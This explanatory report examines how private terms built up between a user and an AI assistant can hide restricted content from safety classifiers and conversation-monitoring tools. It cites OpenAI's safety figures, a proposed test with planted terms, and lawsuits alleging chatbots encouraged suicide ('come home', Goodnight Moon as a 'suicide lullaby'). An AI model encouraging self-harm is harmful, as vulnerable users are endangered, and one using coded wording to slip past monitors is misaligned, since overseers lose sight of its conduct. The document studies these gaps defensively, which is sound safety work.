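Each time the model replies, it receives the earlier messages in the conversation again, so a user can define a term once and use it a hundred messages later. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text, and when a conversation grows too long, the software may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. The definition is often among those messages, so it can be lost while the user is still using the term.

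Memory systems carry information from one conversation to the next, but Ueno notes that current ones mostly keep facts, preferences and summaries, and usually don't record how an expression got its meaning. Suppose the user who calls her sales report "the weather" finishes it every Friday. If the system stores "User finishes the weather on Fridays", a model that reads the note in a new conversation could easily conclude that she is a meteorologist, because the note doesn't explain the term. Storing "User writes a sales report on Fridays" instead wouldn't help the model when she next mentions "the weather", because the note leaves the term out.

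Custom instructions are text that the user writes and the assistant receives at the start of every conversation. They are the most likely place to find a proper definition of a private term, since a user who mentions "the weather" there will probably say what it means. The definition goes out of date if the user starts using the term for other reports as well and forgets to update it.

### Defined terms and shortened terms

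The user defined "the weather", but other private terms are never defined. Another user might start with "the quarterly budget summary that always makes Dan shout", then write "the Dan summary", and after a week just "Dan". The assistant understands each shorter version, so neither partner has a reason to say that "Dan" means the budget summary. A stranger who read only the latest message would think the user was asking for help with a person.

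The experiments suggest that this second kind depends more on the user. The assistant doesn't have to invent anything when a user defines a term, and even 2024 models could follow descriptions that people had shortened. Those models rarely shortened anything themselves. Newer ones do when told to, but may not keep the same words.

Anyone who can read the whole conversation can trace a shortened term back to the longer one. Hua and colleagues studied how people's descriptions changed between rounds in 30 games. In 66 per cent of the changes, the speaker dropped part of the old description and kept the rest, so a reader could find the longer version by searching for the remaining words. A reader could trace "Dan" this way. In 19 per cent, the speaker said the same thing in different words, as when "the mattress that is filled with liquid" became "the liquid-filled mattress". In the other 15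 per cent, the speaker switched to a new feature of the object. Searching for words works less well for the second kind of change and may fail completely for the third, much as comparing characters fails to connect "aquatic product" with "harmony".

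## How assistants' safety rules read a long conversation (2024 to 2026)

The rules for AI assistants are as general as those for social media posts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the uses of its products that the company may prohibit, beginning with "threats, intimidation, harassment, terrorism or violence". The list doesn't specify particular words, so it also covers threats made in private terms.

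OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants from ChatGPT in a public document called the Model Spec. It trains its models to refuse to give instructions that would help someone commit violence, while still answering questions such as a historian's. Nobody can list in advance every way someone might ask for such instructions, so the assistant has to judge each request, using only the part of the conversation that is still in its input.

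OpenAI also checks conversations with separate tools, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, which flag possible violations. Trained staff then read the flagged material and the surrounding conversation, and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can ban the user, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds a credible and imminent threat to other people. It keeps the criteria for notifying them flexible, because someone planning violence may never mention all of the target, the means and the time. That flexibility could help a reviewer who comes across a private term, but the reviewer only reads the conversation if something has flagged it, which was also the weakness in Meta's handling of emoji.

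### One message, one exchange or everything so far

A classifier's output depends on how much of the chat it receives. Suppose a user mentions early on that he is a recovering alcoholic. He also jokingly calls going for a drink "seeing Uncle Pete", and he and the assistant keep using the phrase. Several hundred messages later, he might ask which whisky to buy for Friday, or write that he is seeing Uncle Pete on Friday.

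| What the check receives | "Which whisky should I buy for Friday?" | "I'm seeing Uncle Pete on Friday" |
|---|---|---|
| The latest message | A shopping question | A family visit |
| The message and the assistant's reply | A shopping question, unless the reply mentions his recovery | A family visit, unless the reply mentions drinking |
| The latest message and a note that he is a recovering alcoholic | A worrying question | A family visit |
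| The whole conversation | A worrying question | A plan to drink, if the program connects the phrase with the old joke |

A program that allows the whisky question has lost the context that the man asking is in recovery. "Whisky" has its usual meaning, so that context is all the program needs. "Uncle Pete" is harder because the words have changed their meaning. Someone who remembers that the man is in recovery might still take Uncle Pete for a relative and be pleased that the man is spending time with his family.

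The two failures often occur together because the joke is part of the earlier conversation, so a system that drops the early messages loses the joke along with the rest of them. But the failures need different remedies. The note in the third row is enough for the whisky question, but it doesn't help with Uncle Pete unless whoever writes it also restates the phrase in plain words.

The assistant's reply can also explain the coded phrase. If the assistant understands it and suggests calling a friend before having a drink, a classifier can identify the user's meaning from the reply. If the assistant only says it hopes Uncle Pete is well, both messages look like cheerful remarks about a relative, and the reply gives the classifier no help.

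Reading the whole conversation every time is expensive. A program that rereads everything after each new message would, over 200 messages, read

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 200 = \frac{200 \times 201}{2} = 20{,}100$$

messages, about 100 times as many as if it read each one once. Programs can reuse some of their earlier work, so the real ratio is lower, but a developer with hundreds of millions of users still has a good reason to check short pieces of text first and save the full conversation for suspicious cases. A private term is a problem for this arrangement because the short piece doesn't look suspicious.

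### What OpenAI admitted in August 2025

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

The user in this example states their intent plainly and no word changes its meaning, but after a while the statement no longer affects the replies enough. This is lost context in a broad sense. OpenAI attributes the problem to parts of the model's safety training, which it says may "degrade" as a conversation grows, so the early message may still be in the model's input. If OpenAI is right, giving the model more of the conversation wouldn't be enough to fix the problem.

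OpenAI also reported that some replies had got past the classifiers meant to block them, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was. An unfamiliar phrase or a badly chosen threshold could cause that, and OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds. These failures are therefore not evidence about changed meanings.

In another of OpenAI's examples, someone who hasn't slept for two nights enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might take this as play and respond with curiosity. The mistake would be about whether the person is serious, not what the words mean, and the same mistake can happen with an in-joke.

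The following week, Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) that the company had begun to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to its reasoning models. A slower, more careful model may well handle such a conversation better, but, as with Safety Reasoner, something else has to detect the distress first.

### The figures of October 2025

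Two months later OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reported results for a new version of GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The results for suicide and self-harm follow.

| Result | What OpenAI measured | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| An estimated 65% fewer replies that fell short | Conversations in actual use | Before the new model and other safeguards |
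| 91% of replies acceptable, up from 77% | More than 1,000 difficult test conversations, scored by software | The previous GPT-5 |
| 52% fewer undesired replies | 630 replies to difficult conversations, rated by clinicians | GPT-4o, an older model |
| Over 95% "reliability" | Difficult long conversations based on real situations | Earlier models |

The clinicians came from OpenAI's own network of doctors and psychologists. Across the mental-health tests they agreed with each other on 71 to 77 per cent of replies, so the 52 per cent figure is less precise than it looks. OpenAI also chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so a score of 91 per cent does not mean that ChatGPT fails 9 per cent of the people who mention suicide.

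The last row is the most relevant to the August admission. It covers conversations in which, according to OpenAI, a user asks for instructions for suicide or self-harm. The result is decent evidence that the new model kept refusing dangerous requests after a long conversation. It doesn't show whether the model would have recognized the same request in words that it and the user had settled on earlier in the conversation.

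The estimate from actual use can miss failures involving private terms, though it sounds like the most realistic of the four. To count bad replies to people at risk, OpenAI first has to find their conversations. If a user refers to suicide only by a private term and the detection system misses it, a bad reply isn't counted. The measured rate of bad replies could therefore fall even if these failures stayed as common as before.

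OpenAI acknowledges that detection is hard. It estimated that 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. When signs are this rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases, as they would if the Operation Google classifier were applied to ordinary tweets. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. A developer who set a classifier to treat every odd phrase as a possible code for suicide would get far more of them, since most private terms are presumably about ordinary things such as sales reports and boilers.

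### Safety summaries

In February 2026 OpenAI announced in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. In May it published *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which concerns requests that seem ordinary on their own but not alongside earlier signs of distress or intent to hurt someone.

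The signs may be in a different conversation that ChatGPT would not normally see. For these cases OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier messages that could matter for safety. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern. Mental-health specialists advised on when to write a note, how much of the earlier conversation might matter, and how long ChatGPT should consider it. The work so far covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it would not help with Uncle Pete.

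OpenAI tested the updates on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | Improved by 50% | Improved by 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | Improved by 39% | Improved by 52% |

These are internal tests, and OpenAI gives no rates from before or after the updates. If the share of safe replies in long conversations about suicide rose by half, it was at most two thirds before the updates, since a rate can't exceed 100 per cent. If it rose by 50 percentage points, it was at most half. On either reading, ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of these tests.

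That is a surprisingly poor starting point for a company that had reported over 95 per cent reliability in long conversations the previous October. Both results can be right. In the October test, the user asked for something openly dangerous and the model had to keep refusing. In the May test, the model had to recognise when something said earlier made an innocent-looking request dangerous, which is much harder. The tests may also have used different models.

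The May results are the best evidence here that a developer can reduce lost context. They are not evidence about changed meanings, because OpenAI reports no separate result for conversations in which a word had acquired a new sense. OpenAI writes that earlier messages can change "the meaning of a later request", but it is describing cases like the whisky question, where the words are ordinary and the earlier conversation shows why the person is asking.

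A safety summary might still help with a private term by accident. If it records that a user has talked about suicide, ChatGPT has a reason to be careful with an ambiguous phrase even if it can't interpret it. This works only if the model that writes the summaries interpreted the earlier conversation correctly. It probably would if the user had once spoken plainly, but if they had used the private term from the start, it might record nothing.

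OpenAI also had the summaries scored in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could come from many small errors or a few serious ones. At the extreme, if every summary had scored either 5 or 1, about one in six would have scored 1. A serious error could affect a user's later conversations, for example if the system mistook a novelist's notes on a character for a confession. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in which replies users preferred in everyday chats with and without the summaries, which is reassuring about ordinary use but is little evidence about the few people whose summaries are wrong.

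Some users will also object to the notes in principle. The lawyers who asked a California court to handle the first ChatGPT suits together listed "persistent memory", which stored intimate personal details, among the features that had allegedly made users dependent on ChatGPT. Safety summaries are narrower and serve a different purpose, but they still require OpenAI to keep a record of what people said at their worst moments.

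### "Come home"

Several lawsuits over deaths allege that a phrase had taken on a special meaning between a user and a chatbot. No court has established what happened in these conversations.

The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters. The chatbot was based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. According to the ABA Journal, screenshots show that it professed its love for him and urged him to "come home to me as soon as possible". His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October.

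"Come home" is an ordinary line in a love story between two characters, but given what happened next, it looks like an invitation to die. The boy may have understood it that way while the program was only continuing the romance. If so, they never had a conceptual pact, because they used the same words to mean different things and neither checked. A person in the chatbot's position might have asked what he meant, but language models ask such questions much less often than people do.

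The case doesn't clearly show that a phrase changed meaning, because lost context could also explain it. The suit alleged that he had told the same chatbot about suicidal thoughts in earlier conversations. A system that took those messages into account would have had reason to avoid "come home" even if it didn't know the phrase had a second meaning.

The judge let the main claims proceed in May 2025 but left open whether a chatbot counts as a product, and the case settled before she reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Legal Newsline reports that Judge Anne Conway dismissed the case on 7 January 2026. The parties then had 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Unless the case is reopened,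 it will not settle whether a chatbot is a product. Google was also a defendant, and Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that Google and Character.AI agreed "in principle" to settle several similar suits at the same time.

### "Goodnight Moon"

On 12 January 2026, Stephanie Gray sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of her son, Austin Gordon, the previous November. Gordon was in his early forties and had been in therapy after a long relationship ended. According to the Courthouse News article *Mother says ChatGPT used son's favorite book to encourage his suicide*, the complaint alleges that he became emotionally dependent on ChatGPT in late 2024, and that he called it Juniper and it called him Seeker.

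These names are private terms, and harmless in themselves. The more serious allegation concerns *Goodnight Moon*, a picture book that was Gordon's childhood favourite, in which a young rabbit says goodnight to the things in its room. The complaint says that in October 2025 ChatGPT encouraged him to read the book's goodnights as a preparation for death. CBS News reports that the complaint calls the result a "suicide lullaby".

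A message that mentions only *Goodnight Moon* looks like it comes from a parent at bedtime. A classifier that read only that message would have no reason to flag it, and a reviewer would need the earlier conversation to see what the title had come to mean. To that extent, the alleged facts are consistent with a change in the title's meaning.

If the allegations are true, the assistant failed in a different way. It had proposed the new reading of the title itself. It also had warnings, because Gordon had reportedly discussed his mental health with it in detail and told it that he did not want to die. An assistant can evidently have both the context and the meaning of a private term and still respond dangerously, so a better dictionary of such terms would not prevent this kind of failure.

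An outside check might have caught the problem without any information about the children's book. In the passages CBS News quotes, ChatGPT openly describes the end of existence as peaceful. Those replies alone were grounds for concern, so the case is weaker evidence for hidden meanings than the book makes it seem.

Gray wants the court to make ChatGPT end a conversation automatically when suicide or self-harm comes up, refuse questions about them, and alert an emergency contact if a user expresses suicidal thoughts. These rules would catch open statements, including some that Gordon allegedly made, but not a message about the book. Ending every conversation that mentions suicide would also cut off people who are asking for help.

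The suit concerns GPT-4o. By the time of these conversations, it was no longer ChatGPT's default, though users could still choose it, and OpenAI withdrew it from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, as IBTimes UK reports in *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI's results with newer models therefore can't refute the allegations, which aren't evidence of how those models behave.

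### A conversation nobody stopped

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI on the day it published its admission about long conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their complaint, which alleges that OpenAI "had the ability to identify and stop dangerous conversations" and to flag messages for human review. The company allegedly documented the themes of Adam's conversations in detail but never stopped the conversations, although it used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

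On this account, the system detected the danger but no action followed. No private term was involved, and the system had not lost the context. A rough parallel is the hateful posts that Twitter left online although their meaning was obvious. This lawsuit should therefore not count as evidence for the risks of private language.

### Where the California cases stand

In *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco, coordinated 12 suits on 3 February, including those of Gray and the Raine family, and suspended most activity in them until a trial judge took over. The order is procedural and does not decide whether ChatGPT was responsible. OpenAI supported the coordination. In its February statement, it asked people to reserve judgement, saying that first filings often leave out important circumstances.

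By August the cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October. Eight came from state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. Four came from private plaintiffs in San Francisco, whose lawyers expect these complaints to join the coordinated cases.

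One of those four concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, and also involves a word. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, quotes his father as saying that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Eudaimonia is the ancient Greek idea of a life lived well. His father believes the conversations convinced Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer. Mathias had written on the back of a painting that "the flourishing mind suffers" in the presence of man.

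If ChatGPT and Mathias came to associate "flourishing" with suffering, the word would be a clearer example of a changed meaning than "come home" or *Goodnight Moon*. It is a cheerful word, no blocklist would include it, and a reader who saw it in one message would probably take it as a good sign. But a count of 32 shows only that the word was important in those sessions. A student writing an essay on Aristotle might use it as often. To tell the difference, someone would have to read the sessions in order and see what the word meant at the start, who first used it differently, and whether the other adopted the new meaning.

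## What the public case predicts about private terms

Court filings describe only conversations that ended badly, so they can't show how often a private term hides something from a safety check. Without a direct count, the best guide is precedent. The argument from the public history of coded words has four premises:

1. Safety rules describe meanings in general language, so whoever applies a rule has to know what the words mean.
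2. People with a shared history can use a short expression for something that an outsider would need a sentence to say.
3. When groups on social media did this, moderation systems missed forbidden posts until somebody learned the new meanings.
4. One user and one assistant can build up the same sort of shared history.

If all four are true, the checks on assistants will miss some conversations that break a rule, because a private term conceals the subject.

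The premise about rules is the safest, because Meta and OpenAI both write rules of this kind.

The premise about short expressions has strong support for people, who went from 41 words to eight in the tangram game, but weaker support for assistants. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared human pairs with AI agents in reference games. The human pairs' shared wording was mostly one to four tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), as in "the batman". The agents' shared wording ran to 30 tokens or more because they repeated the full description each time. As with "Uncle Pete", an assistant that spells out the user's short forms would also explain them to any checker that reads its replies.

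Posts that moderation missed are well documented, but not all of them were missed because of their vocabulary. Twitter left up violent posts whose meaning was obvious, so public failure rates would overstate the effect of unfamiliar words. On the other hand, GPT-4's success with TikTok terms probably owed a lot to web pages that explained them, and no such pages exist for a term that two partners have just agreed on.

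As for the last premise, a user can create a private term by defining it, but how often users do so is unknown. Ueno cites a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people talked to a social chatbot seven times over three weeks. Their enjoyment declined and they hardly came to think of it as a friend, so repeated use alone did not produce the closeness that encourages pet names. However, that chatbot was older, and a user can adopt a private term, such as "the weather" for a sales report, without feeling close to the assistant.

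### Where the comparison breaks down

The programs that found drug slang and coded names needed the thousands of examples that a public code leaves, but a private term may appear in only one conversation. It can also be more obscure than any public code, because no newcomer ever has to learn it. In terms of the curves that Fillies and colleagues fitted, the user and the assistant have all the common ground, and the checker may have none.

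But partners have little reason to replace a term that works. People dropped "seggs" when they thought TikTok had learned it, whereas a user who says "the weather" to save time gains nothing by changing it. Most of the public history consists of moderators learning terms and people replacing them, and this mostly doesn't carry over to private terms. A checker that has worked out what a private term means can probably rely on that meaning for some time.

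Users presumably also coin most private terms for brevity. Chinese users invented names under heavy censorship, yet Zhang and colleagues attributed fewer than 7 per cent of those names to avoiding censorship. This makes harmful cases rarer, but also makes odd wording poor evidence of wrongdoing.

The most useful difference is that an AI assistant takes part in the conversation, so a company can ask its own assistant what a private term means. Instagram's filter had no way to get an explanation of "thyghgapp" from anyone.

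### The greenhouse

Suppose a company offers a household budgeting assistant that may explain how investments work but may not give personal investment advice. A checker screens each message before the assistant answers.

Early in a long conversation, a user named Nadia compares a risky property fund to a greenhouse, because everything in it grows fast until somebody throws a stone. The assistant picks up the joke, and they both start calling the fund "the greenhouse". Three hundred messages later, she writes, "Should I put another 2,000 into the greenhouse before winter?" Nadia isn't hiding anything, but a direct answer would break the rule.

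| What the checker receives | What "the greenhouse" appears to be | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The last message | A garden building | Allowed |
| The last ten messages, in one of which Nadia says it is "up a third since March" | Probably a garden building | Allowed, perhaps with some doubt |
| The whole conversation | A fund, if the checker connects the question with the early joke | Forbidden if it makes the connection, otherwise allowed |
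| The whole conversation and a gloss: "Nadia's money in a risky property fund" | A fund | Forbidden |

The ten messages help very little because "up a third" could describe tomato plants. Two hundred might be no better, since the message that explains the joke is even further back. The checker has the evidence if it sees the whole conversation, but it still has to connect two remarks 300 messages apart.

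The gloss removes that step. It would work even with the last message alone, which would save a lot of reading, but the checker would then have nothing to compare the gloss with if it were wrong.

Suppose another user, who owns a real greenhouse, sends the same question. A checker that receives only the last message has identical input in both cases. If it always gives the same verdict on the same text, it must get one of the two wrong, however good the model is.

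### Two hundred conversations in a million

Suppose a private term hides restricted content in 200 of a company's 1,000,000 conversations.

A search for coded meanings that at least 50 users share would find none of the 200, because only one user uses each meaning. Meta's requirement of 50 examples before it lists a slur would exclude them too. A search for the word "greenhouse" alone would find many conversations, nearly all of them about gardening.

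Suppose instead that a checker reads every conversation in full. It catches 80 per cent of the hidden cases and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. It then finds 160 of the 200 and also flags 4,999 others:

$$\frac{160}{160 + 4{,}999} \approx 3.1\%$$

So about 3 in every 100 flags are correct. If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each flag, checking them all would take about 860 hours, or more than five hours for each real case.

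The result depends heavily on how common the hidden cases are, which nobody knows.

| Hidden cases per million | Found | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 5,000 | 0.3% |
| 200 | 160 | 4,999 | 3% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 4,990 | 24% |

The assumed error rate is also optimistic. When given Firoozfar and colleagues' taxonomy, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of uncoded posts, though many of those posts contained suspicious-looking words. For half of its flags to be right with 200 hidden cases, a checker could flag no more than 0.016 per cent of harmless conversations.

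The checker is still useful if a flag leads to a second look rather than a ban. Suppose the company asks for a gloss in each of the 5,159 flagged conversations, and this second check keeps 90 per cent of the real cases and clears 95 per cent of the others. That leaves about 144 real cases and 250 harmless ones, so 37 per cent of the remaining flags are correct. The second check also misses 16 real cases that the first had caught. The improvement would be smaller if the same model did both checks, because it might well misread the same conversation twice.

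### Why grouping conversations can miss a single user's term

Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, built a tool called Clio to study what people use Claude for without having its staff read their conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio turns the summaries into lists of numbers and groups summaries with similar numbers. A model then writes a title and description for each group based on a sample of its summaries. In research, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.

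This last step deliberately removes any group based on a term that only Nadia uses, because a published description of "the greenhouse" might identify her to a friend who knew the joke.

The minimum size doesn't fully explain the problem, though, because Anthropic drops it for safety work, where authorized staff can also trace results to accounts. Much depends on whether the summary captures what the user meant. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it brought together several kinds of abuse whose wording a simple text search would have missed. If the summary describes a user who wants advice on a risky fund, her conversation is grouped with others about investments, and her odd word no longer matters. But if it describes a user who wants advice on a greenhouse, her conversation is grouped with others about gardening, and the later grouping steps work from that mistake.

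The group's average score wouldn't reveal Nadia's conversation either. Anthropic has used Clio to look for gaps in its safety classifiers. It had a model score conversations for concern from 1 to 5, then compared each group's average score with how often the classifiers flagged that group's conversations. If Nadia's conversation scored 5 and 99 gardening conversations each scored 1, the average would be 1.04.

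Reviewers judged 96 per cent of 200 summaries to be accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests, and private terms are most likely to develop in long conversations. The summaries usually kept the more harmful requests, but the model can do that only if it recognizes them as harmful. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that the model may misread slang and phrases that depend on context.

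In a larger test, Clio assigned 19,476 artificial conversations to the correct topic out of 20 broad ones 94 per cent of the time, and it was right 84 per cent of the time on a second set about harmful topics. Claude had written these conversations to fit given topics, so the results show that Clio can sort conversations by subject but don't show whether it can decode a vocabulary that two partners built up over weeks.

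A company could afford to read most conversations once, even if it couldn't reread each one after every message. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio could process 100,000 conversations averaging 1,000 tokens for $48.81. At the same 2024 prices, reading a conversation 50 times as long would cost a little over one cent.

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) adds that each conversation goes into only one group, although about 10 per cent of those on Claude.ai cover several topics. If Nadia spent most of her conversation on grocery bills, her question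 about the fund could be missing from the results for that reason alone.

After privacy testers at Imperial College London linked one group to a popular open-source project, the company made plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially and make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases. The changes are sensible for privacy, but they make the research version even less suitable for finding one user's vocabulary.

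Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, offer a similar tool with a mathematical privacy guarantee. If $x$ and $x'$ are two collections that differ by one conversation, and $M$ is the program that summarizes them, then for any set of possible outputs $E$:

$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

The numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set how much one conversation may affect the output. Let $E$ be all outputs that reveal Nadia's meaning of "the greenhouse", and let $x'$ be the collection without her conversation. No other conversation contains that meaning, so the probability on the right is essentially zero. The chance that the output reveals it when her conversation is included is then at most about $\delta$, which might be one in a million. A better language model inside the tool can't change this. (The guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so it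 would be weaker if she used the term in a hundred.)

A company can't have both this guarantee and a tool that reports one user's private term. To find such terms, it needs a separate check that reads individual conversations, with strict limits on who receives the results.

### Asking for a gloss

The assistant that helped form a term seems the obvious source for an explanation of it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added new words to Gemma, a small Google model, one for each kind of answer they wanted. To teach it a word for "one sentence long", for example, they trained it on 2,100 requests for that kind of answer, each paired with a one-sentence reply. The training changed only the numbers that represent the new word.

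They then asked Gemma what each word meant, using 12 questions per word, though it had never received a definition. A larger model condensed the answers into one long description. To test the description, they replaced the word with it in new requests and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. In the table, 100 per cent means an effect as strong as in the training examples.

| What the new word produced | The word itself | Long description | First one-word synonym |
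|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven words | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions did well on average, but one of them missed most of the effect. The one at 127 per cent overshot, producing worse answers than the word it was meant to explain. A gloss like that could make a checker flag harmless conversations. The weak results for synonyms suggest that a checker should ask for a full explanation rather than a single equivalent word.

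Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked it for "a lack answer", its replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, went from a median of 37 sentences to four. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief", so a gloss can evidently work between models and still mislead a human reviewer. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, which fits this result.

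Nadia's case should be easier because she explained the joke in plain English, and an assistant that still has the message can quote it. Gemma could rely only on the effects of its training. The experiment is encouraging about glosses, but it doesn't measure how accurate they would be for terms agreed in a chat.

Quoting is safer than asking a model to report on its own workings. Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared what 21 open models said about grammar and likely next words with the probabilities they assigned. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. *Looking Inward* (2024), which trained models to predict their own behaviour, argues that some do have special access to facts about themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence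 mixed and describes an experiment in which the correct answer to every example question was listed first. The models picked up the pattern but gave other reasons for their choices.

A gloss of a private term should come with the messages that support it. A reviewer can check "the greenhouse is a property fund" in seconds if Nadia's original joke is attached. A gloss with no supporting message should be trusted much less, because the assistant may have lost the definition and made up a plausible one.

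Even a gloss with a real quotation can be out of date. If Nadia began to call all her savings "the greenhouse", the old joke would explain where the term came from but not what she means now. She and the assistant may also have understood the term differently from the start, in which case the assistant's gloss describes only what the assistant meant by it.

Ordinary words carry a further risk because a model already associates them with other meanings. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of new Korean words, found that a model could keep its existing analysis of a familiar word even when given the correct definition. The task was to explain how a word was formed, not what it meant, so the result is only suggestive for "greenhouse".

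A request to interpret a user's term should also allow the answer that the word has its usual meaning. Anthropic warns in its appendix that if a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. Similarly, asking "What does 'greenhouse' really refer to?" might produce a hidden meaning even when the user means a greenhouse for growing tomatoes.

It's also better to ask in a separate copy of the conversation. Ueno describes research by Habibi and colleagues in which people sometimes changed what a symbol meant to them after an AI suggested another association. If the assistant interrupted Nadia to offer a definition, she might adopt it, and the definition would then be right only because somebody had asked for it.

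### A test with planted terms

Researchers could measure how often checkers miss private terms by writing long conversations in which they know what every term means. Each story would have four versions.

| Version | What the early messages establish | What the last ten messages say | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | Nadia has money in a risky fund | "The fund" | Forbidden |
| Private term | She calls the fund "the greenhouse" | "The greenhouse" | Forbidden |
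| Harmless private term | She calls her daughter's plant-filled bedroom "the greenhouse" | "The greenhouse" | Allowed |
| Ordinary word | She is building a real greenhouse | "The greenhouse" | Allowed |

The last ten messages should be identical in the three greenhouse versions, so that a checker can get all three right only by using the earlier conversation. The drop in detection from the plain version to the private-term version would measure how much the term itself hinders the checker. The harmless versions would show whether a checker merely flags odd phrases. Investment advice suits the test because the researchers wouldn't have to write anything dangerous.

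The stories should use randomly assigned words and avoid known codes, so that a model can't rely on meanings from its training. In some stories the user should define the term, and in others the partners should gradually shorten a longer phrase, as with "the Dan summary", because a checker may handle a clear definition better than a gradual change.

Outside readers would do the same task as the programs. Some would receive only the last message, others the last ten, the whole conversation, or the whole conversation with a gloss. If readers with the whole conversation also failed, the researchers would have planted a term that nobody could decode, so the programs' failure would mean little.

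The glosses need a separate test. For each term, the researchers could collect one gloss from the assistant in the conversation, one from a fresh copy of the same model given only the transcript, and one from a person who read the transcript. They would compare all three with a definition written before the conversation began. If the fresh copy did as well as the original assistant, taking part in the conversation would give the assistant no advantage over a careful reader.

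The harmless conversations would have to outnumber the others. With 400 conversations of each kind, researchers could measure a fall in detection from 80 to 60 per cent to within about 6 percentage points, but 400 harmless conversations would be far too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent. Even among 1,000, they would expect five false alarms, and the actual number could easily be two or ten by chance. With 10,000, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.14 percentage points.

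Scripted terms may be tidier than real ones, so some of the conversations should come from volunteers who work with an assistant for several weeks and then explain their own terms. Those volunteers could also help show how common private terms are, but they would reveal little about how often such terms hide restricted material. At the assumed rate of 200 in a million, even 10,000 real conversations would contain only about two such cases.
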